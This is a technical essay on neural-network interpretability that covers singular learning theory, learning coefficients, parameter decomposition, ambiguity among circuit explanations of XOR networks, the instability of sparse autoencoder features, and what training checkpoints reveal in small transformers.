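Watanabe's singular learning theory covers every kind of degeneracy, including directions in which the function changes but the loss barely does. Daniel Murfet explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that relu rescaling is a dull example because it is available everywhere. The theory is interesting because different solutions to the same problem have different amounts and kinds of freedom. He is also wary of calling all of this symmetry. If the loss is (uv)², for example, changing either u or v alone from the origin leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it.

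The two-unit network makes the measurement simple. Let its outgoing weights be 2 + u and 4 + v, with both incoming weights fixed at 1, and train it to produce 6 relu(x). Its squared error is then proportional to

K(u, v) = (u + v)².

The loss K is zero wherever v = −u. In the square where u and v each run from −1 to 1, the points with K below a small number ε form a diagonal strip with an area of about 4√ε. If the loss were u² + v² instead, each weight would have only one correct value, and the points with a loss below ε would form a disc of area πε.

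| ε | Area where (u + v)² < ε | Area where u² + v² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.0314 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0399 | 0.000314 |

Making ε a hundred times smaller cuts the strip's area to about a tenth and the disc's to a hundredth. The learning coefficient is the exponent that describes this shrinkage. The strip's area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so its coefficient is 1/2, even though there are two weights. The disc's is proportional to ε, so its coefficient is 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the same strip as an illustration. In general, a network with d weights has a coefficient of d/2 if the data determine all of them, and every free direction lowers it. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2. If the engineer also trained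 the two incoming weights, the coefficient of the resulting four-weight network would still be 1/2, because only the total effect on the output matters.

The coefficient depends only on the data and the weights at one moment, so calculating it requires no training history. But it is the same at every point on the line u + v = 0, so it can't distinguish outgoing weights of 2 and 4 from 1 and 5, or show whether the network contains one mechanism or two. Ji and colleagues point out more generally that such measurements alone cannot show which computation a change in geometry reflects. Researchers who track learning coefficients during training have to identify the structures involved by other means.

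Estimating the coefficient for a large model is also difficult. The standard method randomly samples weights near the trained ones and averages the increase in loss. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, the usual sampling settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the distribution they had assumed at the start. They then varied one component at a time, within a region where they had checked that this preserved the predictions. Without such a check, estimates for large models may describe a much wider neighbourhood than the solution itself.

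### Free energy and switches between solutions

The learning coefficient matters to theories of training because of its role in Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner does not hold a single set of weights. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the prior, and revises it as examples arrive. The revised distribution is the posterior. Watanabe showed that after n examples, the posterior probability of a region of weights around one solution is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where the free energy F is approximately

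F = nL + c log n.

L is the average loss per example at the solution, c is the solution's learning coefficient, and the logarithm is natural. A lower F means a higher probability. The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to n, but the penalty for complexity grows only in proportion to log n, so a simple, inaccurate solution can be more probable than a complex, accurate one when there are few examples and less probable when there are many.

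Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.30 and c = 10, and a more accurate one has L = 0.28 and c = 40. Their free energies are equal when 0.02n = 30 log n, near n = 14,400.

| Examples (n) | F, simple solution | F, accurate solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,585 | 1,741 | Simple |
| 14,360 | 4,404 | 4,404 | Neither |
| 30,000 | 9,103 | 8,812 | Accurate |

Because probability depends exponentially on F, the change is abrupt. At 14,000 examples the simple solution is about 600 times as probable as the accurate one, and at 14,700 the accurate one is about 460 times as probable as the simple one. This switch is a phase transition in the sense used in singular learning theory. The formula omits smaller terms, and if these changed the difference in F between the two solutions by 6, the switch would move by about 335 examples. Murfet warns in the AXRP interview that in real systems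 the omitted terms could prevent the predicted transitions, and that only experiments can show whether they occur.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why a network might settle on a shortcut even when its training data as a whole favour the intended behaviour. The example also bears on the choice between decompositions, because the formula gives the odds between the two solutions using only L, c and the number of examples, without any record of how a network reached either solution.

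### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

Gradient descent moves one set of weights along one path, and nobody has shown that it must behave like a Bayesian learner. Kosoy raised this doubt in her review of the proposal by Hoogland and colleagues. She suggests that the theory may need to be extended by replacing exact Bayesian inference, which requires an impossible amount of computation, with gradient descent or another practical procedure. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the gap, comparing a training run to a single particle, for which physics has no meaningful concept of a phase transition. They still conjecture that most of the abrupt changes seen in training are transitions in Watanabe's sense, since the shape of the loss surface governs both. Murfet also says that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent currently has no rigorous justification.

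Some experimental evidence suggests that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data) resembles Bayesian sampling, which here means drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, published in 2021 by Chris Mingard and colleagues, compared how likely each method was to produce a particular function. The two probabilities agreed closely over many orders of magnitude, for several kinds of network and several small data sets, though choices such as the optimiser and batch size made a secondary difference. The team had to approximate the Bayesian probabilities. It identified a function by the labels a network gave to a set of test examples, so the experiments didn't examine the mechanisms that produced those labels.

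If gradient descent closely resembles Bayesian learning, the argument from training history has a problem. A posterior based on independent examples does not depend on the order in which they arrived. So if trained networks were distributed like samples from the posterior, the data and the shape of the loss surface would predict which solutions appear and how often, and the paths of individual runs would add little to the prediction. If the resemblance is poor, the path may matter a great deal, but free energy is then an unreliable guide to what happened along it. Supporters of developmental interpretability who use singular learning theory to interpret training therefore need gradient descent to be close enough to Bayesian learning for the theory to apply, but different enough for the path to matter.

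The small network shows that this isn't quite a contradiction. Suppose many engineers start the two outgoing weights at random values from the same bell curve centred on zero, then train both at once. Gradient descent brings the sum of the weights to 6 and leaves their difference unchanged, so the final differences have the same distribution across runs as the starting ones. A Bayesian learner who took that bell curve as the prior and then learned that the weights must add up to 6 would give the difference the same distribution, because the sum and difference of two such weights are statistically independent. In this case, gradient descent therefore samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, even though the starting values determine how much each unit contributes in any one run.

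Many runs can therefore agree even when history strongly affects each one. Here, though, history determines the division between 2 and 4, and anyone can read that division from the final weights.

### Removing degeneracy from the final weights

Several methods try to deal with degeneracy without using the training history. In a 2024 paper on degeneracy in the loss landscape, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues identified three sources of it inside a network. A layer's activations may be linearly dependent, so that some are weighted sums of others. The gradients passed back to a layer, which measure how the output responds to each activation, may be linearly dependent in the same way. Several ReLU units may also switch on for exactly the same inputs. They proposed describing a network in a form that stays the same when the weights change along the free directions, and argued informally that such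 a description would also have fewer interactions between its parts.

Their technique, the Interaction Basis, replaces individual units with directions in activation space and discards directions that never vary or never affect the output. It would give the small network the single-feature description whether the outgoing weights were 2 and 4 or 1 and 5. A companion paper from 2024, *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version of the technique on real networks. In a model trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and in an image classifier, it found directions that were more relevant to the computation and interacted more sparsely than those from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The technique brought no substantial improvement in language models, and its developers concluded that it was not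 yet suitable for them.

Parameter decomposition, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2025, divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, searches for components that are each the size of the whole network's weights. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed to process any one input, and each should be simple, measured by roughly how many independent patterns its weight matrices contain. The method recovered the mechanisms of toy networks whose designers knew them in advance, including some networks with features in superposition. However, it took a lot of compute, and its results depended heavily on settings the researcher had to choose.

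Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published stochastic parameter decomposition, a version that needs less computation and is less sensitive to hyperparameters. It breaks each weight matrix into very simple pieces and trains a small function to predict which pieces the network needs for each input. During this training, it switches off the pieces predicted to be unnecessary to random degrees and checks that the output is preserved. This tests many joint ablations, so it should also detect pieces that appear important on their own but only cancel each other out. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately than its predecessor and handled slightly larger models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, by Christensen and Riggs, adapted it to transformers. It recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model and found pieces of GPT-2 small, a language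 model from 2019, that corresponded to recognisable topics such as golf.

Success on toy models is good evidence that final weights can be enough, since the method had no access to checkpoints and the designers knew the right answer. It is weaker evidence about large models, because nobody has an independent list of their mechanisms to check the result against. The three conditions also partly serve the purpose that training history was supposed to serve, by selecting one decomposition from the many that add up to the same weights. A researcher who preferred different conditions could get a different decomposition.

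In the two-unit network, every positive input activates both units, so treating the units as separate components means using two components for each positive input. A single component containing all the weights is just as simple by parameter decomposition's measure, and each positive input uses only that one. The method should therefore count one mechanism, whichever of the two engineers trained the network.

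## Experiments that find several decompositions of a finished network

Parameter decomposition produces one description of a network by imposing conditions that a researcher has chosen. To check whether only one description passes the field's ordinary tests, an experimenter has to fix a network's weights and look for others that also pass. Méloux and colleagues did this exhaustively in very small networks.

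### Exhaustive search in small networks

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and then looked for explanations in the two ways they consider typical of the field.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit within it and then interpret that circuit. The team ran every possible circuit with all other units and connections deleted, and measured its circuit error, the fraction of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. The error was zero for 85 circuits. The team then worked through each of these layer by layer, assigning every unit a logic gate (a basic operation such as AND or OR). They chose a cutoff for each unit and counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. An assignment was valid if each unit's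 1s and 0s followed from those of the units feeding it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The other way is to begin with an algorithm and look for units that carry its intermediate results. One algorithm for XOR computes "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs are not both 1", then combines them with AND. To test whether a unit carries "at least one", an experimenter might run the network on (0, 1) and copy the unit's activation into a run on (0, 0). Making the same swap in the algorithm changes "at least one" from 0 to 1 and leaves "not both" at 1, so the answer changes from 0 to 1. If the unit carries that result, the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 possible swaps for each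 intermediate result. The team tried just two algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The team repeated the searches on many networks and found more explanations in larger ones. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are probably too low, because the team skipped circuits that contained most of the network.

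By contrast, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of logic gates a network was trained on at once rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. The team had expected a fall because a network that learns more tasks should have fewer units to spare for each one. Language models are much larger than these networks and also learn many more tasks, so it is hard to tell from these results how ambiguous a language model would be.

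The team also trained a larger network to distinguish MNIST images of handwritten 0s and 1s. They could not search the whole network, so they searched only its last layers, which form a small network with three inputs, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the small network's answers. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network contains at least 3,209, because each of the circuits found can be joined to that one. This shows that a small part of a larger network can be as ambiguous as a small network, but it does not show how ambiguous the rest is.

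### Why the tests do not choose

Circuit error compares final answers, and XOR has only four, so circuits that use different units can pass equally well. A single circuit can also have many interpretations. The paper lists the explanations of another XOR network in detail, and one of that network's circuits has 24 interpretations. One unit, P, is a NAND gate (which returns 1 unless both inputs are 1) in 12 of them and a NOR gate (which returns 1 only if both inputs are 0) in the other 12. The cutoffs explain why both are possible.

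| Inputs to the network | Activation of P | P as NAND (cutoff −0.003) | P as NOR (cutoff 0.321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Between the cutoffs | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

P's activation has three levels, and either cutoff merges two of them. Both readings are accurate, and they count as alternatives only because the search allows each unit a single two-valued gate. A description that kept all three levels would include both readings, so some of the enormous counts probably come from limits on what the explanations can express.

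The search found four algorithms that map perfectly onto this network, but only two are distinct. One of the four is the algorithm described above. Another computes "both inputs are 1" and "both inputs are 0", and returns 1 if neither is true. This is the same algorithm with 1 and 0 exchanged at the intermediate steps, and the paper maps it onto the same units. The remaining two are also versions of each other. They compute XOR in this way and then check again that at least one input is 1, which is redundant. The two distinct algorithms therefore differ in whether the network makes this redundant check, and each fits more than one set of units.

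Interchange intervention accuracy can't determine which units an explanation should name, because it tests only the units in the proposed mapping, and a mapping can omit others that also matter. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, the theory behind the measure. Researchers would have to account for every state of the network and show that any component they leave out makes no difference. In the two-unit network, a circuit containing only one unit would fail this test, because removing the other changes the output. The stricter rule removes one source of ambiguity, but it doesn't determine whether the units are one mechanism or two.

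A preference for simple explanations would be easier to apply, but it did not single one out in these experiments. The team also doubts that one extra unit is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. Following Martina Vilas and colleagues, they also propose borrowing the standards of cognitive neuroscience and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test at several levels of description. An explanation that passed would deserve more trust, but the experiments don't show whether only one would pass.

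New inputs can also eliminate candidates, just as x = −1 separated 6 relu(x) from 6x. Two circuits that agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1 may disagree when an input is 0.5. That disagreement may not matter to someone explaining only the XOR behaviour, but it matters for predicting what the network will do in unfamiliar conditions. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training, the average number of perfect circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Because the noise also changed which networks training produced, the result does not show how far noisy tests would narrow the explanations of any one network.

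Researchers can also accept the ambiguity. On the pragmatic view, similar to that of Williams and colleagues, several explanations can be good because several can be useful. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They also cite a dispute over interventions that may activate pathways the network does not normally use. Critics said explanations based on such interventions could misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that the explanations still allowed prediction and manipulation. The pragmatic reply works best when rival explanations make the same predictions. If they make different predictions for untested inputs, a pragmatist has as much reason as anyone to find out which is right.

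### Superposition

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Researchers look for features instead, but superposition makes them hard to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that superposition relies on only a few features being active at a time.

Suppose that a layer with two units has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

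(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. A later unit reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction. The three directions are not perpendicular, so each feature affects the readings of the others, an effect called interference.

| Active features | Activation | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
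|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, relu sets the two negative readings to zero and the result is exactly right. When features 1 and 2 are active together, each registers at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the layer looks as if none is. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. If each is independently active on 5 per cent of inputs, two or more will be active together on about 0.7 per cent of inputs, but this rises to 50 per cent if each is active half the time.

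Training can rearrange the directions, but the interference in the finished network depends only on where they end up. In practice, researchers see the activations and have to work out the directions from them, which is difficult.

### Why a dictionary need not be unique

Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for this. An autoencoder's encoder converts an activation h into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, with one number for each entry in its dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each number by that entry's direction and adds the results to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Training minimises

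‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (a penalty for using many entries),

where α sets how much sparsity matters. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest numbers.

Two dictionaries can do equally well by this standard. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) writes the activation (3, 1) as 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) writes it as 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1). Both reconstructions are exact and use two entries. For the activation (3, 0), the first dictionary is sparser, because it uses one entry while the second still uses two. So sparsity can identify features that often occur alone, but it helps much less when activations spread evenly across a plane.

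Sparsity can also favour a dictionary that combines features the network keeps separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape, and so can a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The nine-entry dictionary uses only one entry for each input instead of two, so an autoencoder with enough entries will tend to learn the combinations.

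### Disagreement among autoencoders

To measure how much a dictionary depends on chance, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Each had 32,768 entries and reconstructed the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. An algorithm paired the entries of the two autoencoders to make their directions as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if the encoder and the decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). Only 42 per cent of entries were shared. Autoencoders with about 131,000 entries, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

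Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the entries in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. At least some of the unmatched entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test, but the entry paired with it in another autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

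An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its autoencoders were robust to the choice of seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work used smaller dictionaries, and ReLU with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. They also found more agreement between seeds with the ReLU design. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

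Much of the remaining disagreement between autoencoders may be less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each entry of one autoencoder reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable entries mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to make up for how rarely they were active, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

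The unstable entries of different runs also occupied nearly the same region of activation space, but the autoencoders divided that region differently, much as (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but an entry for one of the 20 had about a one-in-four chance of reappearing in another run. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable entry in a real model.

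Changing the autoencoder can make its dictionary more stable but less accurate. Replacing TopK with ReLU and a penalty cut the unstable share to 0.3 per cent, but at similar sparsity the autoencoder then explained 83 per cent of the variation in GPT-2's activations instead of 89 per cent. A dictionary that reappears in every run is easier to trust, but its stability may come from the autoencoder's design rather than from the units GPT-2 itself uses.

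Leask and colleagues asked whether any size of dictionary would contain canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they took entries from a larger dictionary for GPT-2 and added them one at a time to a smaller one. An added entry generally improved the reconstruction if it contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it duplicated existing entries, the reconstruction generally got worse, because it then included the same information twice. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. One of these 657 entries responded to the phrase "make sure".

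To find out whether entries could be broken down, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It reconstructed each direction from about 4 of 2,304 more basic ones. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts associated with science, famous people, Germany and a few other things. A language model that saw only descriptions of an entry's parts could pick the right entry out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so many entries may contain something their parts leave out.

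Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, and do not claim that it lists the features a model "truly" uses. This approach is reasonable for steering a model's behaviour, where the result can be tested, but less helpful for proving that a model has no dangerous feature, since a feature missing from one dictionary may be present in another.

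### Comparison with an untrained network

Even a dictionary whose entries all have clear descriptions may reveal little about what a network learned. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on untrained versions of the same models. The untrained versions included the checkpoint from before training began and copies in which the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 entries and then used them to predict where each entry would be active.

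In many cases the descriptions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The test could give a bad score, as it did when the team fed a trained network a new random vector each time a word appeared. Words then had no consistent representations, and accuracy was close to chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a sparse structure, which random layers might preserve or even strengthen.

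In the later layers of trained models, entries responded to a wider variety of words, while in random models they mostly remained tied to one word or a few. The accuracy of descriptions, averaged over many entries, did not reflect this difference, so the researchers do not conclude from it that autoencoders miss what trained networks learn.

A comparison with the untrained checkpoint uses the least training history possible, a single earlier set of weights. It can show that a supposed discovery doesn't depend on learning, but it doesn't favour one account of the learned computation over another. The researchers didn't need even this checkpoint, because anyone with the final weights can make the versions with random numbers, and these were a harder comparison to pass. On several measures they resembled the trained models more closely than the checkpoint did, perhaps because their weights were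 similar in size to the trained ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues later compared the trained GPT-2 with a randomly initialised copy. Descriptions of the autoencoder's entries could again score well for the random network, but very few of its entries reappeared when the team changed the autoencoder's seed. Repeating the analysis of the finished network therefore revealed a problem that the description scores did not reveal, and it required no training checkpoints.

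### Which differences are real conflicts

These experiments count explanations as different for several reasons, some of them trivial. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the XOR algorithms that differ only by swapping 1 and 0 are equivalent, so researchers don't need evidence to choose between them.

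The NAND and NOR readings of unit P are not equivalent, because a unit with only two levels could fit one reading without fitting the other. But P meets the conditions for both. Sun and Toneva observe that the same network can implement two inequivalent interpretations, and they say this overlap is the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found. Both interpretations are true of such a network, and they conflict only if each is taken to be complete.

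The two dictionaries for coloured shapes are a different case because the six-entry dictionary is a stronger description of the network than the nine-entry one. If the network represents a blue square by adding a direction for blue to a direction for square, then subtracting its activation for a blue circle from its activation for a blue square removes the colour, and the result should be the same for a red square and a red circle. If the network instead has nine unrelated directions, the two results will generally differ. The nine-entry dictionary allows either outcome. Comparing a few activations from the finished network would show whether the six-entry dictionary is justified.

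Some differences are substantial. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each procedure and compared them without using the procedures' descriptions. Their method makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then tests whether the model's internal representations are closer to its own variants' than to another model's. The score is near 1 if the comparison can't distinguish the two models and near 0 if it always can. Pairs of different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting procedure averaged 0.01.

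Sun and Toneva also tried the method on a task where a language model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this. The average score was 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher for reasons they could not explain. The method still depends on identifying which components matter, and it compares two models, so it can't be used to choose between two readings of one model. But the experiments show that finished networks can contain enough information to distinguish sorting from counting, even though both give the right answer.

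### Where training history might have helped

None of these experiments shows that training history would resolve the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues came closest to examining this when they stopped training at different levels of loss. Networks stopped very early had fewer circuits and fewer interpretations of each. Among networks trained for longer, these counts hardly changed, and only the number of algorithms fell slightly when training continued to a very low loss. Because these were separate networks, the comparison does not follow any explanation through training. The team also found several explanations for networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate without any training. Those networks have no training history, so a lack of checkpoints cannot be what makes their explanations ambiguous.

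The disagreement among autoencoders is also a poor argument for studying the original model's training. Each comparison used a single finished network, and the autoencoders differed because of their own starting weights. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's result as a limitation of using autoencoders to stand in for a full model. The criticism is fair, but it gives no reason to think that the model's checkpoints would favour one dictionary over another. Fitting dictionaries across checkpoints might show when an entry appears, but the researcher would still have to choose a dictionary.

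An experimenter could easily save checkpoints while training the XOR network and test directly when each of the 85 circuits first computes XOR. If one circuit did so long before the others, that would be good evidence that the network first learned the task through that circuit, but all 85 would still compute XOR in the finished network.

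## Small networks observed throughout training

Several teams have saved checkpoints throughout the training of small networks and compared them with finished mechanisms that they already understood or could test. If researchers can use training history to decide between competing decompositions of a network, this should be clearest in these cases, because the training record is complete and they can check their conclusions.

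### Arrangements of features

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network with only 18 weights and biases. It compresses six features into two dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = relu(WᵀWx + b).

Each input x contains one active feature with a strength between 0 and 1. Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and b contains one bias per feature. The team showed mathematically that several regular polygons are critical points, meaning that the loss surface is level there and gradient descent slows down nearby. In the pentagon, five of the six features have evenly spaced directions and the sixth has none, while in the hexagon all six features have directions.

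| Arrangement | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, output for the sixth feature always 0 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, output for the sixth feature always 1/12 (its average value) | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the output, so 17 of the 18 directions in weight space matter, and the hexagon's coefficient is half of that, 8.5. In the first pentagon, small changes to the sixth feature's two weights and its bias don't matter either, which leaves 14 directions and a coefficient of 7.

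In samples from the Bayesian posterior, the hexagon replaced the pentagon at between 600 and 700 training examples; the free energy formula predicted a switch at about 600. Stochastic gradient descent also moved between critical points, and the loss plateaued at each one. Some runs passed from a square to the first pentagon and then to the second, and each move lowered the loss and raised the estimated learning coefficient. No observed run went from a pentagon to the hexagon. The theory therefore identified where training paused, but a switch in the posterior did not guarantee the same switch in training.

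Plotting the columns of W in the finished network is enough to show that they form a pentagon, but checkpoints help to explain why they form this shape when a hexagon would be more accurate.

### Stages in two transformers

Researchers next tracked the learning coefficient in networks whose critical points were unknown. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million weights. They estimated its learning coefficient at successive checkpoints and marked a stage boundary wherever the estimates levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model's predictions and attention within each stage.

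| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions came close to the frequencies with which one token (a word or word fragment) follows another |
| 900–6,500 | The model learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attended more and more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
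| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

Their other model, with about 50,000 weights, learned in-context linear regression. Each input lists examples of x and y that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model must predict the next y. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to answer zero, the best guess without using the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, in two further stages, it continued to improve on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales activations, fell to zero over the same period. The researchers conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the learning coefficient during those stages.

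Earlier work on finished models described the induction circuit, in which previous-token heads supply information to induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues detected its growth using scores designed for those heads. The training history therefore showed when a known circuit formed, but did not help decide between accounts of it. It also showed that the heads were beginning to write to and read from a shared part of the residual stream before step 6,500, when neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs yet showed the circuit.

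The language model's coefficient also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which suggests that something in the network became simpler, but the team could not tell what. They call their evidence for a link between degeneracy and development preliminary and leave the question of cause to future work. A newer version of the paper drops the word "Drives" from its title.

### Attention heads and the multigram circuit

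Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the coefficient separately for each attention head in the same language model, varying that head's weights and holding the others fixed. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to group the heads by the shape of the coefficient's curve over training. The groups matched four types of head: previous-token, current-token, induction and multigram. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as "neither ... nor".

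The researchers say they could not have clustered the heads confidently without seeing how the coefficients changed. This is a limitation of their measure at a single checkpoint and doesn't show that the final weights lacked the information. To check the clusters, they used head types they had assigned by studying the finished model's attention patterns and the effects of ablating each head.

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one head's coefficient was clearly higher on computer code. Ablating that head did the most damage on repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters, which supported the idea that it had specialised. These measurements all use the finished model. The training history also showed that this head had formed several thousand steps after the other.

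Training history mattered more in the discovery of a new circuit. The team used text generated by a one-layer model, which could predict only simple patterns, to estimate how much each head contributed to predicting simple multigrams. From about step 6,500, the first-layer multigram heads' coefficients on this text fell relative to their coefficients on ordinary text. This was surprising because ablation suggested that those heads helped predict multigrams throughout training.

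One first-layer head changed its role during training. At step 8,500, ablating it affected the endings of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By step 50,000, ablating it affected many closing brackets and quotation marks, which a second-layer head also specialised in. This could mean that the first-layer head was predicting closing brackets independently, or that it was supplying information to the second-layer head.

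Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes what one component receives from another while leaving the rest of the computation alone. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, but only in the input to the second-layer bracket head. If the heads worked independently, this would have made no difference. On sentences with nested brackets, the replacement increased the loss, and the effect appeared at about the point in training when the team expected the change of role. On sentences with brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training.

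This is the best case here for studying training history, because the falling coefficients led the researchers to a circuit that ordinary ablation had not revealed. But the intervention that distinguished the two accounts also works on the final checkpoint alone, and a brute-force search for the circuit would have been practical. With eight heads in each layer, there are 255 possible groups of first-layer heads and eight possible receivers, so 2,040 tests would have covered every combination for a given kind of text. The training history suggested which heads and sentences to test, which would be much more useful in a model with thousands of heads.

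### A solution that forms and then fades

A structure that disappears before training ends should be a stronger reason to keep checkpoints. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) returned to the regression task but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of M rules. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights, using values of M from 1 to 32,768 and also an unlimited supply of rules.

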